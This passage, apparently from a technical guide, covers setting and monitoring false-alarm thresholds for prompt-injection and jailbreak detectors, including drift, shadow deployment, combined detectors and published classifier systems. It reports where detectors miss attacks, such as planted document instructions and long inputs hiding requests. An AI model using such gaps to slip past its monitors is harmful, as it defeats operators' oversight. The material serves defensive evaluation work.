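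The same thing happens when the operator sets a threshold for each version of the detector and keeps the version that catches the most attacks. If the calibration items happened to score low on one version, that version gets a low threshold, which raises both its detection rate and its true false-alarm rate. Picking the version with the highest detection rate therefore favours thresholds that are too low.

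Azov and colleagues searched over several settings of their detector, including the number of neighbours and the range of model layers. For each combination, they chose a threshold that gave at most 0.1% false alarms on the validation set, then kept the combination that missed the fewest attacks. On the test set, the version built on Phi-3.5 had a false-alarm rate of 0.5% on text, which is at most five alarms among about 1,000 harmless items. The test items also came from different sources than the validation items, so the search may be only part of the reason the rate exceeded 0.1%. Azov and colleagues describe the 0.1% limit as a selection criterion, not a guarantee.

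The cleanest remedy is to choose the version on one set of harmless items and set its threshold on another that nobody has used. Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the complete detector first, including the wording of any prompt, and collecting fresh legitimate items after every change. If fresh items are scarce, the operator can divide δ by the number of versions. For 20 versions, δ falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the minimum for a 1% target rises from 299 to 597 items. The minimum grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions, but the count must include every version the operator tried. *evalci* similarly corrects comparisons between models for all pairs, including those a user might prefer not to report.

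Choosing among many thresholds on one detector causes the same problem. The adjusted p-values of Bates and colleagues solve it because their guarantee holds for all thresholds at once. Operators who use the umbrella method should set α and δ before they see any detection rates, because changing them afterwards to gain a few more detections is another form of selection.

### Beyond the highest score

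An operator with 1,000 harmless items and a 0.01% false-alarm target has no data where the threshold should be. The operator can estimate the threshold from the tail of a smooth curve fitted to the scores, but this works only if the highest-scoring harmless items belong to the same population as the rest, and in attack detection they often do not.

Suppose 99.5% of harmless traffic has scores that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 0.5% consists of benign triggers, such as articles about prompt injection, whose scores follow a bell curve with mean 4. A sample of 1,000 items will contain about five benign triggers. A single bell curve fitted to the whole sample has a mean of about 0.02 and a standard deviation of about 1.04, which puts the 0.01% threshold at 3.9. More than half of the benign triggers score higher than that, so the true false-alarm rate is about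 0.28%, or 28 times the target. A more flexible curve might do better, but five items are too few to determine its shape.

Such a tail may explain PromptShield's shortfall at 0.1% false alarms. Scores that stop at 1 cause another problem. If 0.05% of harmless items receive the maximum score, no threshold can lower the false-alarm rate to 0.01% without stopping every alert.

Rank-based methods avoid this mistake because they do not extrapolate beyond the data. The smallest conformal p-value from 1,000 items is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, however extreme the new score. To reach 0.01%, the operator needs more harmless items, but reviewers need not label them all. With 100,000 logged items, a 0.01% target and δ = 5%, the umbrella rule sets the threshold at the fifth-highest harmless score. Reviewers can start with the highest-scoring item and read down, setting aside attacks, until they have found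 five harmless items. If the top 30 items are attacks, reviewers read 35 items. But if all five harmless items come from one user, the threshold depends on that user's habits, and the operator should repeat the procedure with one score per user.

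## Checking the threshold on live traffic

A threshold that meets its target false-alarm rate on a calibration set will meet it on live traffic only while the harmless part of that traffic resembles the set. The two often differ from the first day because harmless text varies with language, length, topic and product, and the difference grows as users change what they ask for. The operator therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate on the traffic the detector guards, before launch and regularly afterwards.

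### Why the rate moves

Suppose 90% of the harmless prompts in a calibration set are in English and 10% are in Spanish. At the chosen threshold, the detector flags 0.5% of the English prompts and 5.5% of the Spanish ones, or 1% overall. The service then launches in Mexico, and Spanish rises to 40% of harmless traffic. The overall false-alarm rate becomes 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 5.5%, or 2.5%, although neither the detector nor any user's habits have changed.

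Real differences between kinds of text can be much larger. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) scored several kinds of supposedly harmless prompt with a classifier trained to recognise harmful ones. The classifier scored 62% of the creative-writing prompts above 0.5, the level that counts as unsafe. Liu's results for web pages and tool outputs showed that the product matters as much as the topic.

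A detector that scores a long document in segments has more chances to raise a false alarm on it, and one that truncates the document can miss an attack. Leong's test software cut every text at 1,000 characters, so in 200 of 300 long prompts that contained a harmful passage, the classifiers scored only the harmless text around it.

Language also affects detection. In *SEALGuard* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter LlamaGuard caught 58.8% of unsafe English prompts but 41.0% of jailbreaks written in English and nine Southeast Asian languages. The two sets of prompts differ in attack type as well as language, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed to the difference.

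### From curated prompts to real users

With its threshold set for 5% false alarms on 200 curated Dolly prompts, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues found that other detectors had the same problem. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the target false-alarm rate. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, at 1.6%.

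The researchers calculated that chance alone would rarely push a measured rate above about 9%. Most combinations exceeded that, even after a correction for the number of comparisons. The controls already described, with equally small ToxicChat samples and with obvious jailbreaks removed from WildChat, also suggest that sample size and hidden attacks did not cause the high rates.

The most likely cause is that Dolly prompts score lower than real users' prompts, so a threshold set on them is too low. MTK and the linear probe may exaggerate this difference because they use other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. But windowed perplexity uses no reference prompts, and it still flagged between 12.2% and 17.4% of harmless ToxicChat prompts.

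Setting the thresholds on ToxicChat instead brought the false-alarm rates on Llama-2 to between 4.0% and 6.0%. It also lowered the detection rates in the table, which are averages over the twelve jailbreak families.

| Detector on Llama-2 | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
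| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

An operator who had tested MTK only on curated prompts would have expected it to catch 96.5% of these attacks with 5% false alarms. On real traffic, the operator can keep either that detection rate or that false-alarm rate, but not both. The loss was larger for GradSafe on Mistral, where the detection rate fell from 75.4% to 35.0%.

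Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, in both directions, than from Dolly to either, though the transfer was not exact. An operator with no traffic of its own yet should therefore set its initial threshold on public logs of real conversations.

### One threshold, five kinds of text

Biswas tested how well a threshold transfers when the attacks change as well. The three injection detectors' thresholds were set for 1% false alarms on the harmless prompts in a collection of direct injections. Biswas kept them fixed and applied them to that collection and four other kinds of text. Each cell gives the share of attacks missed, then the share of harmless items flagged.

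| Text | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M parameters | Prompt Guard 2, 22M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 54.8% / 1.0% | 53.2% / 1.0% | 83.7% / 1.0% |
| Scams and misinformation planted in documents | 65.0% / 39.7% | 21.7% / 14.5% | 90.0% / 2.7% |
| Instructions in documents that change the reply's form | 69.3% / 39.7% | 69.3% / 14.5% | 96.7% / 2.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% / 1.3% | 1.0% / 16.6% | 8.3% / 19.6% |
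| Harmless prompts with trigger words | – / 46.0% | – / 19.2% | – / 13.0% |

The false-alarm rates vary too irregularly for a fixed correction. ProtectAI's detector has the most false alarms on documents and the fewest on the harmless prompts in the jailbreak collection, while the reverse is true of the smaller Prompt Guard 2. Miss rates range from 1% to 97%, and more than half of the direct injections went undetected even before the text had changed.

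Nearly all the missed attacks scored so low that an application would treat them as certainly safe. Biswas averaged one minus the score over the missed attacks and got between 0.99 and 1.00 in every case with at least ten misses. This is partly because the thresholds lie between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so the average could not have fallen below 0.97. When the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed instructions that change the reply's form, their scores averaged about 0.002, half its threshold. The average of one minus the score therefore reflects the scale of the scores more than how far the attacks fell below the threshold. But an operator who sends only middling scores to a human reviewer would still never see these attacks.

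Biswas ran the planted instructions against two small language models with no other defence, and 41% worked on one and 43% on the other. The instructions that the detectors had missed worked about as often as those they had caught.

The usual calibration error, pooled over all N items, cannot reveal such misses when attacks are rare. Each item can add at most 1/N to it, so m badly scored attacks add at most m/N. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had a pooled error of 0.062 on a set with 60 attacks. If the same 60 attacks were among 600,000 items, they could add at most 0.0001 to the pooled error, while the error on the attacks alone would still be 0.907.

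A low score can therefore be very weak evidence of safety. Its strength depends on how much more often harmless items pass than attacks do. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 passes 96.7% of the instructions that change the reply's form and 97.3% of harmless documents. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.967 ÷ 0.973, or 0.99, so a pass barely changes the probability of an attack. For ProtectAI's detector the ratio is 0.693 ÷ 0.603, or 1.15, so a document that passes is slightly more likely to contain such an instruction than one that nobody has checked. A pass can be strong evidence of safety against other attacks, as with jailbreaks and the larger Prompt Guard 2, where the ratio is 0.012.

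Recalibration can fix only some of these failures. Biswas reset the three detectors' thresholds using the harmless documents themselves, but the detectors still missed between 68% and 100% of the planted instructions because the scores of attacks and harmless documents overlapped. A new threshold would help the general-purpose model that Biswas asked for a verdict, because it generally scored attacks above harmless documents and its frozen threshold flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents.

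The choice between detectors depends on the traffic too. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, the ProtectAI classifier caught none of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate when the harmless prompts contained trigger words, while a simple word-frequency model caught 23%. On a larger set with ordinary harmless prompts, the same classifier caught the most attacks of the models compared at that rate.

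### Shadow deployment

Shadow deployment runs the detector on live traffic and records its alerts without acting on them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the same for software that controls computer networks, and advises continuing until the results are stable across traffic conditions. Reaching stability usually takes longer than collecting enough items. A service with ten million prompts a day receives 100,000 of them in about 15 minutes, but those come only from people using the service at that time of day. A shadow period should cover at least a few full weeks and every large customer.

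*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes such a period for a program that watches a working AI agent for signs of fabricated content. On its first run, a rule against repeated boilerplate misfired on a star-rating field that about ten of the agent's sources shared, and it would have misfired every day. The developers changed the rule the same day to ignore short rating fields, and the program then raised no alarms for 26 days. By the zero-alarm formula, this gives 95% confidence only that false alarms would occur on fewer than about 11% of days, assuming that days are independent. The 26 days provide no evidence about detection, because the program caught nothing.

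The flag rate in the shadow period gives a ceiling on the false-alarm rate:

FPR ≤ flag rate / (1 − base rate).

If a detector flags 1,300 of a million prompts and attacks are rare, its false-alarm rate is at most about 0.13%. That doesn't show whether the detector meets a target of 0.1%, so the operator has to read some alerts. If reviewers look at 200 random alerts and find 60 attacks, about 70% of the alerts are false, and the false-alarm rate is about 0.09%. Sampling error in the 70% gives a range of 0.083% to 0.099%, and the range is wider if the alerts come from a few users.

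An overall rate can hide a group that gets most of the false alarms. An overall rate of 0.1% can mean 3% for one customer who sends 2% of the traffic and 0.04% for everybody else. The operator should therefore split the shadow results by language, length, product and customer. Each group needs its own sample of at least 2,995 harmless items, with no alarms, to show a rate below 0.1%. With 50 groups, a 95% test will on average wrongly fail two or three that meet the target, so the operator should take a second sample from any group with a surprising result before changing its threshold.

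The shadow log should also count the items that received no score. Leong asked three reasoning models to score prompts within a limit of 16 tokens. None returned a valid score in 100 attempts, because the hidden reasoning these models write before answering used up the limit. Software that turns an empty reply into a default score would treat all of them as safe. With OpenAI's o3, half the simple harmless prompts got a valid score at 46 tokens, while harmful prompts with an optimised string attached reached the same rate at 117 tokens. The harmful prompts were also longer, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, an operator who set the limit by testing harmless prompts would lose scores mainly on attacks.

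Shadow results come from users who do not know that the detector exists. Once it starts blocking requests, some harmless users will rephrase and resend them, which changes the number of prompts and alerts. Operators can measure this effect by first turning on blocking for a small random share of users.

### Charts for the flag rate

After launch, a control chart shows whether the flag rate has moved more than usual. The simplest version draws limits three standard deviations either side of the normal level:

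flag rate ± 3 √(flag rate × (1 − flag rate) / n).

With a million prompts a day and a flag rate of 0.13%, the operator expects 1,300 alerts a day, with limits at 1,192 and 1,408. These limits are too tight if alerts cluster by user, as they usually do, so taking the standard deviation from the shadow period's daily counts is safer. If that is 90 instead of the formula's 36, the limits are 1,030 and 1,570.

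Such limits are slow to reveal a small lasting change. Suppose the daily count rises by 90, one standard deviation, and stays there. Each day has only a 2.3% chance of crossing the upper limit, so the chart takes 44 days on average. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small excesses instead. With z for the day's count in standard deviations from normal, the operator calculates

C = max(0, yesterday's C + z − 0.5)

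and investigates when C exceeds 5. This finds the same rise in about ten days on average, and without a change it gives a false signal about once in 900 days if the counts follow a bell curve. A second chart for falling counts can reveal a broken detector.

A chart can also follow all the scores, including those below the threshold. Leong's main monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a frozen sample of harmless ones and measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. It detected the change without a false alarm in 86.8% of 800 test runs. But in those runs the traffic switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, which no real service should expect. When Leong simulated attacks mixed into harmless traffic at a constant rate, this monitor detected them reliably only when they made up at least 20% of the traffic. CUSUM, and a similar chart that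 averages recent scores with fading weights, needed 4% and more than 900 prompts. In most channels, ordinary attacks are too rare to ever reach 4%.

The monitor has its own false-alarm rate, which also fails to transfer to different traffic. Leong's monitor had a rate of 4.3% on harmless prompts of one kind and 23.4% on a mixture that also included code, creative writing and long conversations. Resetting its limits with a representative sample lowered the rate to 2.6%. Leong's two runs of CUSUM on mixed traffic gave conflicting results, with a false-alarm rate near 100% in one and 6.6% in the other, so operators should test CUSUM on their own traffic before relying on it.

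A chart of alerts can't show the attacks that a detector misses, because they pass through as ordinary traffic. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) address this with two small probes on a safety classifier's internal state. One estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other the chance that an "unsafe" verdict is wrong. A rise in the first estimate suggests missed harm, and a rise in the second suggests over-blocking. They added ten kinds of harmful content, which the probes had not been trained on, to traffic guarded by Llama Guard 3, raising its share steadily from zero. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, when the new content made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. About 420 items of it would have arrived by then. The method can reveal a large campaign, but it would be unlikely to detect one attack in 10,000.

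### When to recalibrate

A chart signal is a reason to read alerts before changing anything. An operator should also check the threshold after any known change, such as a new product, language or large customer or a new version of the detector, and on a fixed schedule in case a chart has missed a slow drift. The order of the steps matters:

1. Read a random sample of recent alerts, and a separate sample from any group whose rate has jumped.
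2. If the extra alerts are attacks, leave the threshold alone, because raising it would let the attacks through.
3. If they are harmless and come from one source, such as a customer's template, correct that source, as the developers did with the star ratings.
4. If they are harmless and widespread, draw new calibration items from recent traffic, set aside the attacks among the highest scores and choose a new threshold.
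5. Compare the old and new thresholds on other recent items and on a stored collection of attacks before switching.

For the last step, Sandoval and Topcu decide in advance to reject an update if detection is lower, or over-blocking higher, than before the drift by more than a set tolerance. If they reject an update, they label more items, and if the labelling budget runs out, they retrain the classifier itself. In 100 simulated episodes of drift, adjusting the probes was enough in 79 within the labelling budget and in 87 when only the supply of data limited labelling.

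Frequent recalibration raises the chance of setting a bad threshold at some point. If each new threshold has a 5% chance of exceeding the target false-alarm rate, an operator who recalibrates every month has a 46% chance of at least one bad threshold in a year, assuming the draws are independent. A smaller δ for each round lowers the yearly risk but requires more harmless items.

### Reweighting for a known change

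When only the mix of traffic has changed, the operator can reuse the old calibration items. Each item gets the weight

w = share of its kind in live traffic / share of its kind in the calibration set,

and the threshold becomes the score above which the items' weights add up to the target share of the total weight. In the example of the launch in Mexico, with 9,000 English and 1,000 Spanish calibration items, each English item counts 0.6 ÷ 0.9 = 0.67 times and each Spanish item 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4 times. Uneven weights make the threshold less precise. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is 5,000 here, half the number of items.

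Reweighting assumes that only the shares of each kind of harmless text have changed, and that each kind still scores as it did before. If the new Spanish speakers ask about different things from the old ones, the weights are wrong. Every kind must also appear in the calibration set, because a missing language has no examples to weight.

The share of each language in the traffic is easy to count. For changes without such labels, the usual method trains a simple classifier to tell old items from new ones and turns its output into weights for the old items. Leong tried this with four safety classifiers, using their internal representations of each text as input. For three of them the method failed silently. The representations had so many dimensions that the simple classifier separated the 300 old items from the new ones perfectly and gave every old item a weight close to zero. A safety limit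 then raised all those weights to the same minimum. Equal weights have no effect, but they gave an effective sample size of 300 out of 300, which looks ideal. Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions restored useful weights for the two classifiers on which Leong tried it. The experiment does not show that reweighting controls false alarms, because Leong measured how often a set of possible labels contained the right one, and all the new items were harmful.

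Another weakness of weights from unlabelled live traffic is that they also fit any attacks in that traffic. During a large campaign, they give more weight to harmless items that resemble the attacks, which raises the threshold.

### Harmless users and attackers

An operator can keep a false-alarm rate under control by measuring it, because harmless users do not write their prompts with the detector in mind. Their habits change for reasons unrelated to the threshold, so last week's harmless traffic is a reasonable guide to next week's, and regular samples show when it no longer is. A detection rate measured on test attacks may not hold for later ones, because attackers look for whatever gets past the detector and design new attacks partly in response to it.

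Detection can get worse over time even when attackers aren't trying to evade the detector. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) combined 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless chatbot prompts, dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When they retrained it every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, compared with 95.8% for the fixed detector. Retraining on human labels did no better. A 0.1% false-alarm rate corresponds to at most about 20 harmless prompts, so the comparison depends on few items.

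This kind of retraining works only while new attacks resemble old ones closely enough for the current detector to catch them. With one week of initial labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector could not reach a 0.1% false-alarm rate. Piet and colleagues expect it to perform poorly against an entirely new technique, and they assume that attackers neither know about the detector nor adapt to it. Tehabsim and colleagues also tested only published attacks, none of them adapted to their detectors, so even the lower detection rates after recalibration may overstate how often the detectors would catch a determined attacker.

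An operator can report a false-alarm rate with the dates and traffic it covers, and update it by sampling new traffic. A detection rate should come with a list of the attacks used to measure it, and the operator has to test again whenever a new kind of attack appears, even if the threshold and the false-alarm rate have not changed.

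## Combining detectors and counting repeated checks

Companies usually place several detectors around a model, and an agent's detector may check hundreds of documents in one session. Both practices change the false-alarm rate, and multiplying the individual rates predicts the new rate only if the errors are independent.

### Alerting on either detector or on both

Suppose detectors A and B each have a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 70%. The operator can raise an alert when either fires, which raises both rates, or only when both fire, which lowers both. The size of the change depends on how often the two fire together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use an identity for the failures of two safeguards that also holds for alerts:

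P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two alert rates, and ρ is the correlation between the alerts, which is 0 if they are independent. The chance that at least one detector fires is p₁ + p₂ − P(both). The table compares independent detectors with a pair whose alerts have a correlation of 0.3 on both harmless items and attacks.

| Rule | False alarms, independent | False alarms, ρ = 0.3 | Detection, independent | Detection, ρ = 0.3 |
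|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1% | 1% | 70% | 70% |
| Either fires | 1.99% | 1.69% | 91% | 84.7% |
| Both fire | 0.01% | 0.31% | 49% | 55.3% |

Two detectors each flag 100 of 10,000 harmless items. If they were independent, they would both flag about one of the same items, but at a correlation of 0.3 they both flag about 31. Multiplying their false-alarm rates therefore gives a figure about 31 times too low for a rule that raises an alarm only when both detectors flag an item.

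The operator should also compare each rule with using A alone at a different threshold. If A's scores follow two bell curves, A alone would catch about 77% of attacks at 1.69% false alarms, so the "either" rule's 84.7% is a clear gain. At 0.31% false alarms, A alone would catch about 54%, so at this correlation the "both" rule is only slightly better than raising A's threshold.

### Why detectors make the same mistakes

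Detectors trained on similar attacks tend to react to the same harmless text. Shire and Kim found that harmless documents with security vocabulary got injection scores close to certainty, although they contained no override instruction. They suspect their detectors learned attack vocabulary, but did not test this directly. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) sorted a sample of one detector's false alarms on NotInject, the set of harmless prompts with trigger words. Technical instructions made up 30%, discussion of security or platforms 26%, words with a second meaning 20%, and creative or role-play prompts 16%.

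*Send a SCOUT First* (2026) mapped the errors of several injection detectors on one set of samples and found that they were concentrated in certain areas but did not fully overlap. Buying detectors from different companies may not reduce the overlap much, since *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites research in which language models from different vendors agreed on most of the cases that both got wrong.

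Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on the chat model Vicuna, using 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. The safeguards were a guard model, two probes, two text filters, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that queries the model on scrambled copies of the prompt and takes a vote. Each safeguard alone left between 8% and 39% of the prompts unanswered. In total, 60% of the prompts were refused under at least one safeguard, compared with the 81% expected if false refusals were independent across safeguards.

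Much of that overlap came from the model itself, which refused 8% of the prompts with no safeguard. If it refused the same eight prompts under every safeguard and the remaining refusals were independent, the result would be about 68%.

When the researchers ran all seven safeguards together, the system refused 83% of the prompts, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. The system prompt and the scrambling change what the model reads, so adding up the results of separate tests doesn't give their combined effect. An operator should therefore measure the false-alarm rate of the whole system, even after measuring each part.

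The extra refusals added little protection. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards together let through 57% of optimised attacks, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone and 47% predicted from testing each separately. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled let through fewer attacks than its stronger member. Under an "either" rule, a weak detector contributes its false alarms even if it catches no new attacks.

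### Votes and combined scores

With more than two detectors, the operator can require a majority to flag an input. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark of injection detectors for web agents, notes that such a vote makes false alarms less likely but catches fewer attacks, since an alert from one detector is no longer enough.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) combines votes from detectors on several layers of one model and derives a bound on the false-alarm rate that shrinks exponentially as layers are added. If each layer has a false-alarm rate of 10% and half must flag a text to raise an alarm, a bound of this kind is exp(−2L × 0.4²) for L layers, or about 0.2% for 20 layers. The bound requires the layers' errors to be independent, which is a strong assumption for layers that process the same text in sequence. If 1% of harmless texts set off every layer, the false-alarm rate can't fall below 1%,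 however many layers vote.

The best rule for combining detectors may be something other than "either", "both" or a majority. Barreno, Cardenas and Tygar (2007), in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, used the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on optimal tests, to find the decision rule with the best possible ROC curve. The operator measures how often each combination of verdicts occurs among attacks and among harmless items, then ranks the combinations by the ratio of the first frequency to the second (the likelihood ratio). The system alerts on the highest-ranked combinations until they use up the allowed false alarms. Because the frequencies are measured for whole combinations, the method accounts for correlation between the detectors.

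Combining scores keeps more information than combining verdicts. Cunningham and colleagues took a weighted average of the raw scores of a probe and a small fine-tuned classifier. With every system set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the average let through fewer jailbreaks than either detector alone, and fewer than a combination of two fine-tuned classifiers. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. The researchers tuned the averaging weights on the test set, which favours the combinations, but equal weights did nearly as well.

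### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap detector on everything and a costly one only on what the cheap one flags. An alert needs both stages to fire, so

overall FPR = FPR₁ × FPR₂, overall TPR = TPR₁ × TPR₂,

where the second-stage rates apply only to items that the first stage flagged.

Suppose the first stage of a cascade flags 5% of harmless items and passes only flagged items to the second stage, which would flag 0.1% of harmless items if it ran on all traffic. If the two stages' errors were independent, the cascade's false-alarm rate would be 0.005%. If the first stage instead flagged every harmless item that the second would flag, the second would flag 2% of the harmless items it received, and the overall rate would be 0.1%. The detectors tend to wrongly flag the same text, so the operator should plan for a rate near 0.1%.

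The cascade's detection rate is less uncertain, because it must lie between 88% and 90%. The first stage can therefore have a false-alarm rate that would be far too high if its alarms blocked anyone, as long as it misses few attacks. Its false alarms use computing time, but in this example the compute-heavy detector still reads only about one harmless item in 20.

The operator should set the second threshold on harmless items that the first stage has flagged. If the first stage flags 5% of harmless items, the second may flag up to 2% of those and still meet an overall target of 0.1%. Confirming the 2% rate takes 149 flagged harmless items with no second-stage alarms, whereas confirming the 0.1% rate directly takes 2,995 random harmless items with no alarms. The first stage must still screen about 3,000 harmless items to find those 149, but reviewers label far fewer.

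### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published two generations of such a system, both aimed at jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an input classifier and an output classifier on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Either classifier could block an exchange. Their prototype withstood a long red-teaming contest but refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai.

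For an improved version, the researchers searched over pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on the whole system's false alarms:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more than the unguarded model on multi-turn WildChat conversations
- at most 5% on single-turn WildChat prompts
- at most 5 points more than the unguarded model on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

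Measuring both classifiers together avoids any assumption about how their errors overlap. The combined system blocked over 95% of synthetic jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a sample of 5,000 production conversations. According to Anthropic's announcement, this increase was not statistically significant.

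The second generation, Constitutional Classifiers++, replaced the separate input and output classifiers with ones that read the reply together with the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues built it in steps and used WildChat to set the thresholds of the earlier versions. They calibrated single-stage systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. For a two-stage version, they set the second stage's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat on its own. They set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known red-team attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. The paper does not give the calibration rule for the final system.

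In that final system, a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned classifier. The verdict depends on a weighted sum of the two raw scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. In a month of shadow deployment, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, so it cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges the probe escalated.

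| System | Production queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Single classifier on whole exchanges | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The 0.05% is a flag rate, so the false-alarm rate can be no higher. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper counts all refused queries and does not report how many were harmless. If one query in 10,000 was a real attack that the system caught, the false-alarm rate was 0.04%.

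Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the earlier system's 0.38%, but the older figure is a share of conversations and the newer one is a share of queries. Compared with the paper's rebuilt version of the older design, the drop is about a third, and two of the intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one. In the first three rows, thresholds set to flag about 0.1% of WildChat flagged less than 0.1% of production traffic, so WildChat was a cautious choice here.

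A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden test questions. Red-teamers found one such vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the older design's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. It is therefore plausible but not firmly established that the final system is harder to attack, especially since the questions and rewards changed between contests. No attack on the final system got answers to all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Experts outside the contest found such universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

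### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes that look for requests to help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their cascade has two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold and as an attack if it is at or above the upper one. It asks a language model only about the scores in between. For harmless prompts,

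FPR = share above the upper threshold + share in between × the language model's FPR on those.

If 0.1% of harmless prompts score above the upper threshold, 8% score between the two thresholds, and the language model wrongly flags 1% of that 8%, the overall false-alarm rate is 0.18%. No second detector checks the prompts above the upper threshold, so the overall rate can't be lower than their share. Anthropic's cascade doesn't have this limit, because it gives a second score to every exchange that the probe flags.

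Kramár and colleagues found the lowest error when the system sent roughly 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It then did better than the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. This error is a weighted average of the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic (weight 50), the rate of missed attacks (weight 5) and the false-alarm rate on harmless security questions (weight 2). They set the thresholds using only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the weights put the threshold where the slope of the ROC curve is 50/5 = 10. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, that threshold is best when a missed attack is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

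The researchers reported false alarms separately for each kind of traffic. The long inputs in the last two columns average more than 900,000 tokens, and the attacks among them hide a harmful request in a large body of code.

| Detector | Ordinary short prompts | Harmless security questions | Harmless security conversations | Ordinary long inputs | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked for a verdict | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 0.7% | 6.1% |
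| Probe averaging all tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe (learned weight for each token) | 0.3% | 10.1% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 6.0% | 9.8% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Sliding-window probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Some of these rates come from small samples. The percentages for security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so 11.5% is probably 7 conversations out of 61. Even the rates on ordinary prompts are several times higher than the 0.1% a provider might want, which is one reason to have a language model check the uncertain cases.

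On long inputs, the probes trained on short prompts either missed harmful requests or flagged harmless text. When a probe averages over 900,000 tokens, a short harmful request hardly affects the score. Taking the highest-scoring tokens avoids that problem, but every extra token is another chance for a stray high score, and the probe in the table flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. A smaller version flagged 7.8%. The sliding-window probe averages over ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average, which kept both errors low without long training examples. Training on long inputs also worked, but cost about 22 times as much.

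### Many checks in one session

An agent that reads many documents gives its detector many chances to raise a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless documents is

1 − (1 − FPR)ⁿ.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an agent that reads 200 documents has an 18% chance of being interrupted by a false alarm, and one that reads 1,000 has a 63% chance. When this chance is small, it is close to the number of checks multiplied by the false-alarm rate. At the ceiling of 0.05% per query, users who send Claude 20 queries a day would have, on average, at most about a 1% chance of a false refusal each day.

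The formula can be tested on Liu's replayed agent tasks. The table sets n to the average number of tool outputs per task, which is 3.5 on AgentDojo and 2.3 on τ-bench.

| Detector and benchmark | Outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, by formula | Tasks blocked, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1, AgentDojo | 3.5% | 11.7% | 12.4% |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo | 29.5% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1, AgentDojo | 31.9% | 73.9% | 53.6% |
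| Sheltron, τ-bench | 4.4% | 9.7% | 6.7% |
| Prismor, τ-bench | 46.2% | 75.5% | 67.7% |
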